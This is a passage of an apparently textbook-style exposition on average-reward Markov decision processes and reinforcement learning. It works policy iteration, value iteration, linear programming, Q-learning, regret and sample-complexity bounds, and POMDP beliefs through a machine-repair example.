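Howard's 1960 book introduced policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The evaluation step solves the optimality equation with the policy's own action in place of the maximum. The improvement step uses the resulting h to pick the best-scoring action in each state. The steps below apply policy iteration to the machine, starting from "never repair".

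1. The evaluation equations are g = 10 + 0.2 h(Worn) and g + h(Worn) = 6 + h(Worn). They give g = 6 and h(Worn) = −20.
2. In the Worn state, running scores 6 − 20 = −14 and repairing scores −8 + 0 = −8, so the policy switches to repair.
3. The second equation becomes g + h(Worn) = −8, which gives g = 7 and h(Worn) = −15.
4. Running now scores −9 and repairing still scores −8. Nothing changes, so the method stops.

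The switch raises the score in the Worn state by 6, and the new policy spends a sixth of its steps there, so we can predict that the gain will rise by 6 × 1/6 = 1. An improvement step never lowers the score in any state, so it never lowers the gain. If a switch affects only transient states, the gain stays the same and the bias rises. In a finite unichain model, the method therefore eventually stops, as long as it keeps the current action in a tie.

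Outside unichain models, the evaluation step can fail. For the policy "stay where you are" at the two sites, the equation for A requires g = 5 and the equation for B requires g = 4, so the linear system has no solution, which makes the failure easy to notice. Giving each state its own gain and improving with the nested pair fixes this. Moving from B then leads to a gain of 5 rather than 4, so the policy switches from staying at B to moving.

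The other limit is the number of states. Solving n equations by direct elimination takes on the order of n³ operations, so twice as many states means about eight times the work in each round.

### Relative value iteration

Value iteration avoids solving equations. It starts from any guess, usually zero, and repeatedly sweeps over the states, replacing each state's value with the right-hand side of the optimality equation. After N sweeps from zero, the values are the V_N(s) of the derivation, so they grow by about g per sweep without limit. In 1963 White proposed relative value iteration, which subtracts the value of a reference state from every state's value after each sweep. This keeps the numbers small and leaves the choice of actions unchanged.

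With Good as the reference state, the machine gives these figures.

| Sweep | h(Worn) after the sweep | Better action in Worn | Lower bound on gain | Upper bound on gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | run | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | −7.2 | run | 6 | 9.2 |
| 3 | −9.76 | run | 6 | 8.56 |
| 4 | −11.81 | run | 6 | 8.05 |
| 5 | −13.45 | run | 6 | 7.64 |
| 6 | −14.76 | run | 6 | 7.31 |
| 7 | −15.05 | repair | 6.76 | 7.05 |
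| 8 | −14.99 | repair | 6.99 | 7.05 |
| 9 | −15.00 | repair | 6.99 | 7.00 |

Repairing scores −8 in every sweep, and running scores 6 + h(Worn), where h(Worn) is the value from the previous sweep. Repairing therefore scores higher once h(Worn) falls below −14, which happens after the sixth sweep. An agent that looked at most six steps ahead would never repair.

The bounds come from each state's increment, which is its new value, before the subtraction, minus its old value. In sweep 7 the increments are 7.05 for Good and −8 + 14.76 = 6.76 for Worn. The smallest increment is a lower bound on the gain of the policy that takes the chosen actions, and the largest is an upper bound on the best gain. Because h cannot keep rising or falling along a run, its changes average out to zero, so the chosen policy's gain is a weighted average of its increments. In each state, any other policy's increment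 is no larger than the chosen policy's, so its gain cannot exceed the largest increment.

The sweeps can therefore stop when the largest and smallest increments differ by less than a chosen ε. *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs* (2018) shows that the resulting policy is then within ε of the best gain. After sweep 7, the bounds are already enough to choose the machine's policy, because "never repair" earns 6 and the lower bound is 6.76.

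It is not safe to stop as soon as the increments stop changing, because they can stay constant for several sweeps before reaching the best gain. In the machine example, the increment for Worn is exactly 6 for six sweeps in a row. Puterman conjectured in his 1994 textbook that one could stop once the difference between the largest and smallest increments settles. Ashok and colleagues refuted this with a two-state model whose best gain is α from both states. Its increments are 0.9α and α in both of the first two sweeps, so the test stops there with an error of 0.1α in one state. Since α can be any positive number, the error can be arbitrarily large.

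### Periodic chains

Suppose a machine wears out on every run and the owner forbids running it when it is Worn. It then alternates between earning 10 and paying 8, so its gain is 1. Relative value iteration started from zero never converges, because h(Worn) alternates between −18 and 0. The increments of 10 and −8 swap between the two states at each sweep, so the bounds on the gain stay at −8 and 10.

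Adding self-loops fixes this. At each step, with probability one half, the state stays the same and there is no reward. This halves every policy's gain but leaves the policies' ranking and h unchanged, and it breaks the strict alternation. *Performance Bounds for Policy-Based Average Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) credits the transformation to Schweitzer in 1971. In a calculation, it means averaging each new value with the old one. For the alternating machine, the first sweep then gives −9 for Worn, halfway between −18 and 0. Applying the original equation to that value gives increments of 1 and 1, so both bounds equal the correct gain.

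Adding self-loops can slow convergence in a model that would converge without them. Once the policy for the original machine has settled on repair, each plain sweep shrinks the error in h(Worn) to a fifth of its previous size, while an averaged sweep shrinks it only to two-fifths.

Lee and Ryu prove convergence rates that hold whether or not the model is periodic. They measure error as the distance between the increments and the best gain. In a weakly communicating model, this error also bounds how much gain the chosen policy loses. With averaging, the error after k sweeps is at most a constant divided by √k. Another variant pulls each sweep back towards the starting guess, less strongly over time, and improves the bound to 8D/(k + 1), where D is the largest error in the starting guess for h. No method in a broad family that includes all of these can guarantee an error below D/(k + 1).

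For the machine, D can be as low as 7.5, so the error is guaranteed to fall below 0.1 only after about 600 sweeps. Plain value iteration reached that level in eight. *Revisiting Value Iteration* (2025) proves that the error, measured by the span, shrinks at a geometric rate, meaning by a constant factor. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because Lee and Ryu's hard examples have more states than the method has had sweeps. In models like that, a reward at one end may not yet have affected the value estimates at the other.

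### Linear programming

The third method searches over state-action frequencies rather than policies. Let μ(s, a) be the long-run fraction of steps in which the state is s and the action is a. *Large Scale Markov Decision Processes with Changing Rewards* (2019) formulates the problem as maximising Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a), where the fractions are non-negative and sum to 1, and the fraction of transitions into each state equals the fraction of steps spent there. The objective and constraints are linear in μ, so standard linear programming software can solve the problem.

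For the machine, write x for running it Good, y for running it Worn and z for repairing it. The problem is to maximise 10x + 6y − 8z subject to

x = 0.8x + z and x + y + z = 1.

The first constraint gives z = 0.2x. Substituting this into the second gives y = 1 − 1.2x, and the objective becomes 7 − y. The best choice is y = 0, so x = 5/6, z = 1/6 and the gain is 7. Dividing each fraction by the total for its state gives the policy. The agent spends all its time in the Worn state on repair, so it repairs in that state with probability 1.

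Every linear programme has a companion, called its dual. Here the companion looks for the smallest g for which some h satisfies

g + h(s) ≥ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′)

for every state and action. This is the optimality equation with the maximum written as a list of inequalities. *Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems via the Linear Programming Dual* (2019) credits the idea to Manne in 1960. Even a rough guess is useful, since any g and h that satisfy the inequalities give an upper bound on what any policy can earn.

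A state whose frequencies are all zero is a warning sign, because the programme's answer can be wrong there. In the two-site example, the solution puts all the time on staying at A and does not specify an action at B. The 2019 formulation allows any action there. That is safe under its assumption that every policy keeps visiting every state, but an agent that starts at B and stays there earns 4 instead of 5. In the example of the machine that can be sold, the programme gives a gain of 7 even for an owner who has already sold.

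*Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) handles these cases with a fuller programme. It gives every state a positive starting weight and adds a second set of variables for movement before the process settles. If each site has a starting weight of one half, the variable for moving from B to A equals one half, which supplies the missing instruction.

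*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that linear programming solves an MDP with rational rewards and probabilities in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the model's description. However, Ashok and colleagues call linear programming slow in practice on larger models.

### When the start matters or the model is too large

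Value iteration also works poorly when the gain depends on the starting state. For the machine that can be sold, the increment for Sold is always 3 and the others approach 7, so the bounds settle at 3 and 7. These bounds are still correct, but they never meet. The value of Sold relative to Good eventually falls by 4 with every sweep. Increments that settle at different levels suggest a multichain model, though the six sweeps at 6 show that a slow communicating model can look the same for a while. It is safer to check which states can reach which before starting.

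Ashok and colleagues base their fix on that check. They first find the end components, which are sets of states and actions within which the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other. The sale example has two, {Good, Worn} with running and repairing, and {Sold}. The gain is the same everywhere within a component, so the test on increments works there, with self-loops added if necessary. They then collapse each component to a single state where the agent can either stay and collect the component's gain or leave. This leaves only the navigation problem, and in the sale example staying for a gain of 7 is better than selling for a gain of 3.

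All three methods, in their plain forms, become impractical when the state space is very large. Twenty machines that share one repair crew have 2²⁰ combinations of Good and Worn, about a million, which value iteration can handle. Forty machines have about a trillion, and storing one eight-byte number for each combination takes nearly nine terabytes, so the program runs out of memory before it completes a sweep.

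A second algorithm by Ashok and colleagues can leave most of the model unexplored. It simulates runs from the starting state and refines its bounds only where those runs go. In their example, the agent reaches one component with probability at most 0.001 and no reward exceeds 20, so that component can add at most 0.02 to the answer. If the user wants a precision of 0.1, the program doesn't need to build that component. On most of their test models, their methods ran much faster than an existing tool based on linear programming. How much work this saves depends on the starting state. If every region is likely to be reached and affects the answer, the program still has to explore the whole model.

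### Action gaps

The gap of an action is the amount by which it falls short in the optimality equation:

gap(s, a) = g + h(s) − [r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′)].

For a Worn machine, the gap is 0 for repairing and 7 − 15 − (6 − 15) = 1 for running. The agent lost this 1 by running the machine at step 7 of the ten-line log. The objective of the linear programme reduced to 7 − y for the same reason, since running a Worn machine with frequency y lowers the gain by y. The coin-flipper runs a Worn machine in one step out of seven, so its gain is 7 − 1/7, or about 6.86.

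When h is not unique up to a constant, the gaps can depend on the solution chosen. Boone avoids this by using the bias of a bias-optimal policy. He shows that in a communicating MDP the gaps are never negative, and that an agent's expected shortfall against the best gain is the sum of the gaps of its actions, up to an error that stays bounded however long the run. In a single log, chance also affects the shortfall. The agent earned 60 over the ten logged steps, 10 less than it would have earned at the best gain. If the machine was still Good after step 10, the one action with a gap accounts for 1 of this, and wear that came sooner than average accounts for the other 9.

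When the gap is small, a small error can change the decision. If the computed h(Worn) is too high by more than 1, running looks better than repairing, as happened in the first six sweeps. More generally, if each action's score may be off by as much as e, the agent may choose any action whose gap is below 2e. A small gap also limits the damage, because one wrong choice loses only the gap in reward. But a wrong policy loses that amount at every opportunity, so an agent that never repairs ends up losing 1 per step.

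The gap doesn't measure how much error in the model the policy can tolerate. A repair happens once in six steps, so its cost could rise by 6, from 8 to 14, before the gap disappeared. The policy tolerates less error in the chance of wear, p. The gap for running a Worn machine is (4 − 14p)/(1 + p), which reaches 0 at p = 2/7, or about 0.29. The estimate from the ten-line log, one in three, was above that.

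In a multichain model, the gap can make a bad action look good. With a bias of 0 for Sold, selling the Worn machine for 50 has a gap of 7 − 12.5 − 50 = −55.5, so it looks far better than repairing, but it lowers the gain from 7 to 3. Zurek and Chen's bound on lost gain therefore has two parts. The first is the largest drop in achievable gain that the policy's action causes in any state, multiplied by the expected number of times the policy takes gain-lowering actions. The second is the error in the ordinary optimality equation. Selling can happen only once and lowers the achievable gain by 4, so the first part is 4, the amount the owner loses in every later step.

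## Learning a policy from experience

Every method so far uses the transition probabilities to compute a policy. An agent that has just taken over the machine doesn't know that a run wears it with probability 0.2. It sees only transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It can estimate the probabilities by counting and then solve the estimated model, or it can skip the model and correct a table of action values after every step, as Q-learning does.

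For average reward, the value of an action is its score in the optimality equation minus the gain:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − g + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′).

The largest Q in a state equals h(s). With h(Good) = 0, the Q values are 0 for running the machine when it is Good, −15 for repairing it and −16 for running it when it is Worn. An agent with these three numbers can act optimally without knowing any probabilities, because it only has to pick the action with the largest value in the current state.

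### Three update rules

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives r and arrives in s′. Write M(s) for the largest current estimate in state s, and α for a small step size. Schwartz's R-learning (1993) uses the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r − ρ + M(s′) − Q(s, a)],

where ρ is an estimate of the gain. If a was the best-looking action in s, the agent also updates

ρ ← ρ + β[r + M(s′) − M(s) − ρ].

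Relative value iteration Q-learning, which Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar analysed in 2001, has no separate estimate of the gain:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r − f(Q) + M(s′) − Q(s, a)].

Here f(Q) is a number read off the table, such as the value of one fixed reference pair. Differential Q-learning, by Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021), first computes an error and then uses it twice:

δ = r − R̄ + M(s′) − Q(s, a)
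Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ
R̄ ← R̄ + ηαδ.

R̄ is the gain estimate, and η sets how fast it moves relative to the table.

The main difference between the rules is how they estimate the gain. R-learning does not update ρ after exploratory actions, because they would distort it. Relative value iteration Q-learning sets the table's undetermined constant so that f(Q) ends up equal to the gain. With (Good, run) as the reference pair, the machine's values settle at 7, −8 and −9. If the agent rarely visits the reference pair, every update uses an out-of-date value for it. Differential Q-learning does not use a reference pair. Each update changes R̄ by η times the change in the table, so if everything starts at zero, R̄ is always η times the sum of the table.

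Averaging the rewards received would be simpler, but it works only if the agent is evaluating the policy it is following, as Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) point out in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*. An agent that averaged the rewards in the coin-flipper's experience would put the gain at 6.86, although the best policy's gain is 7. Using the error δ avoids this problem because, with R̄ = 7 and the correct table, δ averages zero for every action in every state, including bad actions.

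Schwartz did not prove that R-learning converges. The convergence proofs for the other two rules require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, and the step sizes to shrink at a suitable rate. According to the literature review in *Achieving ε⁻² Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the early proofs assumed roughly a unichain model, and later ones extended to weakly communicating models. These proofs don't establish how many steps the agent needs to get good estimates.

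### Two updates on the machine

Take lines 3 and 4 of the ten-line log, with all estimates at zero, α = 0.1 and η = 1.

1. The agent runs a Good machine, earns 10 and finds it Worn. The error is 10 − 0 + 0 − 0 = 10, so Q(Good, run) and R̄ both rise to 1.
2. The agent repairs the machine for −8 and finds it Good. The error is −8 − 1 + 1 − 0 = −8, so Q(Worn, repair) falls to −0.8 and R̄ falls to 0.2.

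The agent's estimate for repairing a Worn machine is now −0.8, which is lower than its estimate for running one, still at the starting value of 0. Suppose the agent always takes the action with the higher estimate. After lines 5 and 6 the machine is Worn again, and this time the agent runs it and keeps running it. R̄ climbs to 6, Q(Worn, run) settles at about 4.1, and the error shrinks to zero. The agent never repairs again, so it never corrects its estimate for repairing. Its estimates are consistent with everything it now sees, but it earns 6 per step instead of 7.

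### Reward centering

The gain estimate also helps an agent that discounts with γ close to 1, where large values make actions hard to tell apart. Most of each value is the same in every state, and under "always repair" at γ = 0.999 this common part is 7/(1 − γ) = 7,000. The agent has to learn it separately for each state, even though only the difference of 15 matters.

Reward centering subtracts an estimate of the gain from every reward. Naik, Wan, Tomar and Sutton proposed it in 2024. If the estimate is exactly 7, the values become about 2.5 for Good and −12.5 for Worn. A poor estimate still helps, since subtracting 6 instead of 7 reduces the part that all the values share from 7,000 to 1,000.

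In practice the agent learns the estimate with the δ of differential Q-learning, after multiplying M(s′) by γ. Wan and colleagues give the limit of this procedure for a fixed policy in a model with n states. Every value falls by η/(1 − γ + ηn) times the sum of all the values. For the machine with η = 1, this leaves about 11 and −4, which still differ by 15 but have lost almost all of the large common part. Setting γ = 1 turns centred Q-learning into differential Q-learning.

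### Exploration and regret

The stuck agent needed to try repairing again. The usual fix is to take a random action now and then. This is enough for the machine but can be hopeless in other problems. If reaching a reward takes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions, and any mistake sends the agent back to the start, an agent choosing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts.

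Jaksch, Ortner and Auer's UCRL2 algorithm (2010) explores by optimism instead. The agent keeps a range of plausible values for every reward and transition probability. It finds the plausible model with the highest achievable gain and follows the best policy for that model until it has doubled its visits to some state-action pair, then recomputes. Suppose the agent with the ten-line log knows everything except the chance of wear. It has seen two wears in six runs, which at 95% confidence fits any chance from about 4% to 78%. At 4%, "always repair" would earn 9.3 per step, so the agent keeps repairing, which lets it keep seeing Good machines and improve its estimate. The agent that trusted its estimate of one in three stopped repairing and would never have found the mistake.

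The cost of learning is the regret, the reward that the agent would have earned at the best gain minus what it earned:

regret after T steps = Tg − (r₁ + … + r_T).

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer bound it using the diameter D. For each ordered pair of states, take the shortest expected travel time that any policy achieves. The diameter is the largest of these times. For the machine it is 5, because a Good machine takes five steps on average to wear, while a repair takes one. For S states, A actions per state and rewards between 0 and 1, UCRL2's regret is at most

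34 D S √(A T log(T/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. They also prove that for any algorithm there is a model on which the expected regret is at least a constant times √(DSAT). The two bounds grow with T in the same way but differ by a factor of about √(DS). The upper bound is very loose for the machine. At δ = 0.05, it exceeds T, which is the most an agent could lose anyway, until about four million steps.

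These bounds cover the worst model for each T, which can have gaps too small to detect in T steps. For one fixed model the regret grows much more slowly. Boone gives an algorithm whose expected regret in any communicating model grows like K log T, with the smallest constant K that any reasonable algorithm can achieve. (Reasonable here excludes an agent that does well only on a few favoured models.)

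The constant measures how much reward the agent loses while ruling out other models. Before it can be confident in repairing, the agent must rule out that a Worn machine sometimes recovers while running. Running loses 1 and a recovery is worth 15, so running would be the better action if the chance of recovery were above 1/15. At that threshold, each run without a recovery is 14/15 as likely as it is under the true model. The agent must bring the combined likelihood ratio down to about 1/T, which takes log T / log(15/14), or about 14.5 log T, runs of a Worn machine. Each run loses 1, so over a million steps the agent loses about 200, even though the best policy never runs a Worn machine.

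### Why the span can be far smaller than the diameter

With rewards between 0 and 1, the span of the best policy's bias is never larger than the diameter D, because an agent in the worst state can reach the best one in at most D steps on average and loses at most 1 per step on the way. For the machine, rescaling the rewards to this range reduces the span from 15 to 15/18, or about 0.83, while the diameter is 5.

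The difference can be much larger. Suppose the machine has a warning light that comes on in each step with probability one in a million and affects nothing. The state now includes the light. Reaching "Worn with the light on" takes about a million steps whatever the agent does, so the diameter is at least a million. But the light doesn't change future rewards, so the span is still 0.83. The two differ because the diameter includes the time needed to reach every state, even one the agent has no reason to visit, while the span measures only how much reward depends on where the agent starts.

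### How many samples a good policy takes

Regret measures the reward an agent loses through mistakes made while learning. If the agent has a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action, its mistakes lose no reward, and the relevant measure is the number of samples it needs to find a policy whose gain is within ε of the best. Rewards are again between 0 and 1, and δ is the allowed chance of failure.

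In 2024 Zurek and Chen proved a bound of about SAH/ε² samples for weakly communicating models, ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is an upper bound on the span. The agent needs to know H in advance because it solves a discounted problem whose horizon 1/(1 − γ) is about H/ε. This is much shorter than the 10¹⁹ steps needed for an exactly optimal choice in the climbing example, because here the agent is allowed to lose up to ε.

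For models that are not weakly communicating, B + H replaces H, where B bounds the expected time any policy spends in transient states. Suppose one way of running a machine has a one-in-a-thousand chance per step of ruining it permanently. The agent needs on the order of a thousand samples to see that happen once, however small the span is.

Q-learning has been slower to reach such rates. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (Jiao, Woo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the basic update but changes the discount factor and step size on a schedule. The agent doesn't need to know the span. In a weakly communicating model, it can estimate the best gain to within ε with about SA(span/ε)³ samples. Finding a policy whose gain is within ε of the best takes about SA(span/ε)⁵, so halving ε multiplies the samples by 32. Several agents can share the work by periodically averaging their tables, which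 divides the samples each agent needs by the number of agents.

Chen and colleagues reach 1/ε² with a simple variant that adds the self-loops used earlier for periodic chains. They assume that some state is reachable from every other state under every stationary deterministic policy. The machine meets this assumption because it can always become Worn, but the two sites don't, because an agent that stays at A never reaches B.

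The rate treats everything except S, A and ε as a constant, and that constant may be huge. In the proof's measure of error, each update multiplies the error by at most a factor that depends on K, the longest expected time to reach the special state. For the machine, K is 6 and the factor is about 0.9996, so the proof guarantees that a full update reduces the error by only 0.04%. Value iteration with self-loops actually shrinks the machine's error to two-fifths of its size.

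The best possible rate is now known up to a constant factor. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, study the plug-in approach, in which the agent takes the same number of samples from every pair, estimates the probabilities by counting and solves the estimated model. Solving it with a suitable discount factor takes on the order of

SAH log(SA/δ)/ε²

samples, and no method that fixes its sample sizes in advance can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Earlier bounds had extra logarithms of 1/ε. Solving the estimated model without discounting needs no advance knowledge, but D replaces H in the bound. In the warning-light example, that could cost a factor of about a million.

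| Method | Kind of model | Known in advance | Samples for an ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurek and Chen's 2024 reduction | Weakly communicating | H | SAH/ε², with extra logarithms |
| Jiao and colleagues, Q-learning | Weakly communicating | Nothing about the span | SA(span)⁵/ε⁵, with extra logarithms |
| Chen and colleagues, Q-learning | One state reachable under every policy | That such a state exists | SA/ε², times a constant that depends on the model |
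| Zurek and Chen, discounted plug-in | Weakly communicating | H | SAH log(SA/δ)/ε² |
| Zurek and Chen, direct plug-in | Communicating | Nothing about the span or diameter | SAD log(SA/δ)/ε² |

These rates describe how the difficulty grows, but they are of little use for deciding how many samples to collect. The 2026 theorem for direct plug-in has a leading constant of 54, and the sample count scales with the square of that constant. For a choice between repairing and not repairing, with a 5% chance of failure, the theorem gives a requirement of about 42 million samples per pair. But about 60 are enough, because the agent only has to establish that the chance of wear is below 2/7.

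### Which optimal policies data can certify

Finding an exactly optimal policy, and knowing that it is optimal, is harder than finding one within ε of the best, which is often good enough. Boone and Tuynman (2025) call a policy Bellman-optimal if no action has a negative gap when the gaps are computed from that policy's own gain and bias. Their paper, *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, shows that an algorithm that works across all communicating models can certify an optimal policy in finite time exactly when the model has only one Bellman-optimal policy. The same condition applies whether the agent is looking for a gain-optimal, bias-optimal or Blackwell-optimal policy.

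The original machine meets the condition because running it when Worn has a gap of 1. Under Boone and Tuynman's stopping rule, learning stops once every model that fits the data has the same unique Bellman-optimal policy. For the machine, with δ = 0.05 and actions chosen at random, that would take roughly 27 million steps.

The machine with a fast setting fails the condition. When the owner forbids running it Worn, the fast and normal settings both have a gain of 7 and tie in the optimality equation. Only the fast setting is bias-optimal, but no amount of data can certify that. If the fast setting wore the machine with probability 0.4001 instead of 0.4, the normal setting would have the higher gain, and a finite record can't exclude 0.4001. An agent that stopped and declared the fast setting optimal would be likely to do the same on the slightly different machine, where it would be wrong.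 For the same reason, the agent can't certify a gain-optimal policy, even though both settings are gain-optimal on the actual machine.

The agent can still guess correctly in the long run. Solving the estimated model at each step isn't enough, because noise in the estimates keeps breaking ties at random. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm treats actions as tied if their estimated gaps are within t^(−1/4) of zero after t steps, and then compares them by bias. The estimation error shrinks faster than this tolerance, roughly like t^(−1/2), so real ties stay within the tolerance and any real difference eventually exceeds it. The probability of a wrong guess goes to zero for every criterion up to Blackwell optimality, but the agent can't tell when its guess has become right.

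Near-optimal policies don't have this problem, so the impossibility result is compatible with the sample bounds above. An agent that picks the wrong setting because of a difference of 0.0001 in the chance of wear loses almost no reward per step.

### Experiments with neural networks

None of these guarantees covers agents that replace the table with a neural network. Wan and colleagues tested five discounted algorithms on tasks that never end. Four (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO) controlled simulated robots in 15 tasks. In five tasks nothing ever reset the robot, in five the simulator reset it when it fell or flipped, and in five the agent decided when to reset. DQN, SAC and PPO played six Atari games. Each algorithm had ten runs on each of its tasks. In the main tests, a run lasted 3 million steps for the robots and 5 million for the games.

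Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 made most results worse. On the Humanoid robot with automatic resets, the four algorithms lost between 42% and 75% of their advantage over random actions. Adding 100 to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but it lowered performance in almost every combination, and in several the agent did worse than random.

They then added reward centering, which removed the effect of the constant and much of the damage from a high discount factor. Across the 15 robot tasks, the average improvement ranged from 9% for PPO to 158% for SAC. SAC's figure comes almost entirely from one robot, Swimmer, which improved by 2,273%. SAC's average improvement over the other 14 tasks was 7%.

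The comparison also favoured centering somewhat. The centred versions were tried with 15 combinations of discount factor and step size for the gain estimate, while the originals were tried with two discount factors, and only the best result for each was reported. With only ten runs per setting, the best of 15 will tend to look better than the best of two even if centering has no effect. This could explain some of the small improvements, but it is unlikely to explain those on Humanoid, where three of the four algorithms improved by more than half with automatic resets.

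The study partly replicates the 2024 work on centering, with which it shares an author. In both, centering protected against a constant added to the rewards. A discount factor close to 1 only slowed learning in the earlier work's smaller tasks, but in this study's larger tasks it often lowered the final result too.

Wan and colleagues compared two training objectives and found that counting rewards after a reset worked better. They trained agents either on the endless task or only up to the next reset, then ran both on the endless task for 10,000 steps. On Humanoid, SAC earned an average reward of 8.01 per step after endless training and 6.16 after training only up to the next reset. The endlessly trained agent fell about 164 times, compared with once or twice for the other, and each fall carried a penalty of 10, but its more aggressive movement earned enough reward to outweigh the penalties.

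*Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASAC, an algorithm that optimises the average reward directly. It adapts soft actor-critic (SAC), which gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions random. ASAC drops the discount factor and subtracts a learned estimate of the gain from each reward. This determines the values only up to an added constant, which ASAC fixes by subtracting the value of one reference state-action pair. On six robot tasks with 20 runs each, ASAC learned faster and reached higher scores than three earlier average-reward algorithms.

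That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of average reward, because all four algorithms use it. The three older ones also lack SAC's randomness bonus, and they ran with the settings from their original papers, except that one had a larger memory. They barely learned on three robots, which is surprising because their designers had reported good results on the same family of tasks. The tuning, the version of the simulator or the penalty for resets may explain the difference.

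Adamczyk and colleagues show that SAC, a discounted method, does badly on Swimmer at the usual discount factor of 0.99 and solves it after careful tuning. This supports their complaint that discounting adds a setting to tune, but Swimmer is unusual. When Wan and colleagues raised the discount factor, SAC and TD3 improved about eightfold on Swimmer but did worse on most other tasks.

Adamczyk and colleagues list three earlier papers that report average-reward algorithms beating discounted counterparts on simulated robots. The agreement is encouraging, but each paper introduced its own average-reward algorithm, and all three used tasks from the same suite. Wan and colleagues had no such algorithm to promote, but they left average-reward methods for future work. The evidence shows that average reward can work with neural networks and avoids a sensitive setting. It is too weak to show that average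 reward beats a discounted method that is equally well tuned and uses reward centering.

### Reading a learning curve

A learning curve plots the average reward over recent steps against time. Different faults can produce similar curves, so it helps to check other evidence too.

| What goes wrong | What the curve looks like | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops trying a good action | Rises, then stays flat below the best level | Force the neglected action, or restart from other states |
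| The discount factor is too low | Rises smoothly to a flat, lower level | Raise the discount factor |
| A large constant dominates the values | Rises slowly or not at all | Add a constant to every reward; apart from the constant, the curve shouldn't change |
| The state drifts into new territory | Stays low and never settles | Plot the states visited |
| The agent makes an irreversible mistake | Drops in some runs and never recovers | Plot each run separately |
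| Network training collapses | Reaches a good level, then falls sharply | Plot each run separately, and test saved copies of the policy |
| The table's free constant drifts | May stay flat while all the values rise or fall together | Fix the value of one reference pair |

The greedy learner on the machine has a flat curve at 6, and so does an agent with γ = 0.9 that has learned its discounted problem perfectly. Forcing some repairs would fix the greedy learner but would not change the discounted agent.

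In the HumanoidStandup task, where a robot has to get up from the floor, Wan and colleagues found that a DDPG agent got stuck in a small region of poor states for a long time. Leaving the region was possible, but the agent explored too weakly to find a way out. Resetting the robot at random, with a probability of at most 1% per step, raised DDPG's final result by 35% and SAC's by 201%, measured relative to random actions.

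Swimmer's curve was also low, but for a different reason: the simulator recorded the angle of the robot's front segment without wrapping it at a full turn. Over the first million steps the angle drifted to about −50 radians, or eight turns, so the network kept receiving values it had not been trained on. Wrapping the angle improved SAC's result by 1,027% without changing the simulated physics.

Averaging over runs can hide the fault completely. On Reacher, a task in which a robot arm has to touch a target, DDPG found a decent policy and then collapsed in half of its runs. Averaging five good runs with five failed ones gives a mediocre curve that doesn't describe any of them.

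## Deciding when the state is hidden or the model is uncertain

In a plain MDP, the agent averages over chance outcomes and ignores their spread, even when it is large. Starting from Good, ten steps of "always repair" yield 100 if the machine never wears and only 10 if it wears on every run.

Averaging in this way requires the agent to know which state it is in and what the odds are. Often it knows neither.

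### Hidden states and beliefs

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a set of signals to the usual states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) uses a version in which taking action a in state s moves the world to a new state s′ and produces a signal o, with joint probability P(s′, o | s, a). The agent sees the signal but not the state or the reward. If the signal always identifies the state, the model is an ordinary MDP. If there is only one possible signal, the agent learns nothing from it, and the model is called blind.

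The agent's belief b is its probability distribution over the states, given everything it has done and observed. After action a and signal o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = Σ b(s) P(s′, o | s, a) / P(o | b, a),

where the sum runs over the states s, and the denominator is the total probability of seeing that signal.

Suppose the agent can no longer see whether the machine is Good or Worn. It can't see the current reward either, because a reward of 10 or 6 would reveal the state during that run. Instead, after each run, a sensor reads "worn" with probability 0.9 if the machine is Worn and 0.2 if it is Good. The agent can order a repair at any time for 8, needed or not, and a repaired machine is certainly Good.

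After one run from Good, the machine is Worn with probability 0.2. The chance that it is Worn and the sensor reads "worn" is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The chance that it is Good and the sensor reads "worn" is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A "worn" reading therefore raises the probability that the machine is Worn to 0.18/0.34, or 0.53. A "good" reading lowers it to 0.02/0.66, or 0.03.

On the next run, the agent first allows for new wear, which raises its probability of wear from 0.53 to 0.62 in the first case and from 0.03 to 0.22 in the second. A second reading of "worn" then raises these probabilities to 0.88 and 0.57.

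| Readings since the last repair | Belief in Worn | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| worn | 0.53 | run |
| good | 0.03 | run |
| worn, worn | 0.88 | run |
| good, worn | 0.57 | run |
| worn, worn, worn | 0.98 | repair |
| good, good, worn | 0.57 | run |

The last two rows end in the same reading, but the right action is to repair in one and run in the other. The agent would look inconsistent in a log that omitted the earlier readings or the belief.

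Repairing is the better choice only when the belief is above about 0.94. The threshold is this high because each run produces another reading, and if that reading is "good" the agent may avoid an unnecessary repair. At a belief of 0.88, for example, a run earns 6.47 on average, less than the agent's long-run average of 6.68, but the reading makes running worthwhile. Without the value of that information, the threshold would be about 0.83.

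| What the agent does | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| repairs after every "worn" reading | 5.25 |
| never repairs | 6.00 |
| ignores the sensor and repairs after every 11 runs | 6.36 |
| repairs after two "worn" readings in a row | 6.61 |
| repairs after three "worn" readings in a row | 6.67 |
| repairs when the belief passes 0.94 | 6.68 |
| sees the state and always repairs a Worn machine | 7.00 |

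An agent that trusts every "worn" reading does worse than one that never repairs, because many of its repairs are on Good machines.

### Why no algorithm solves every case

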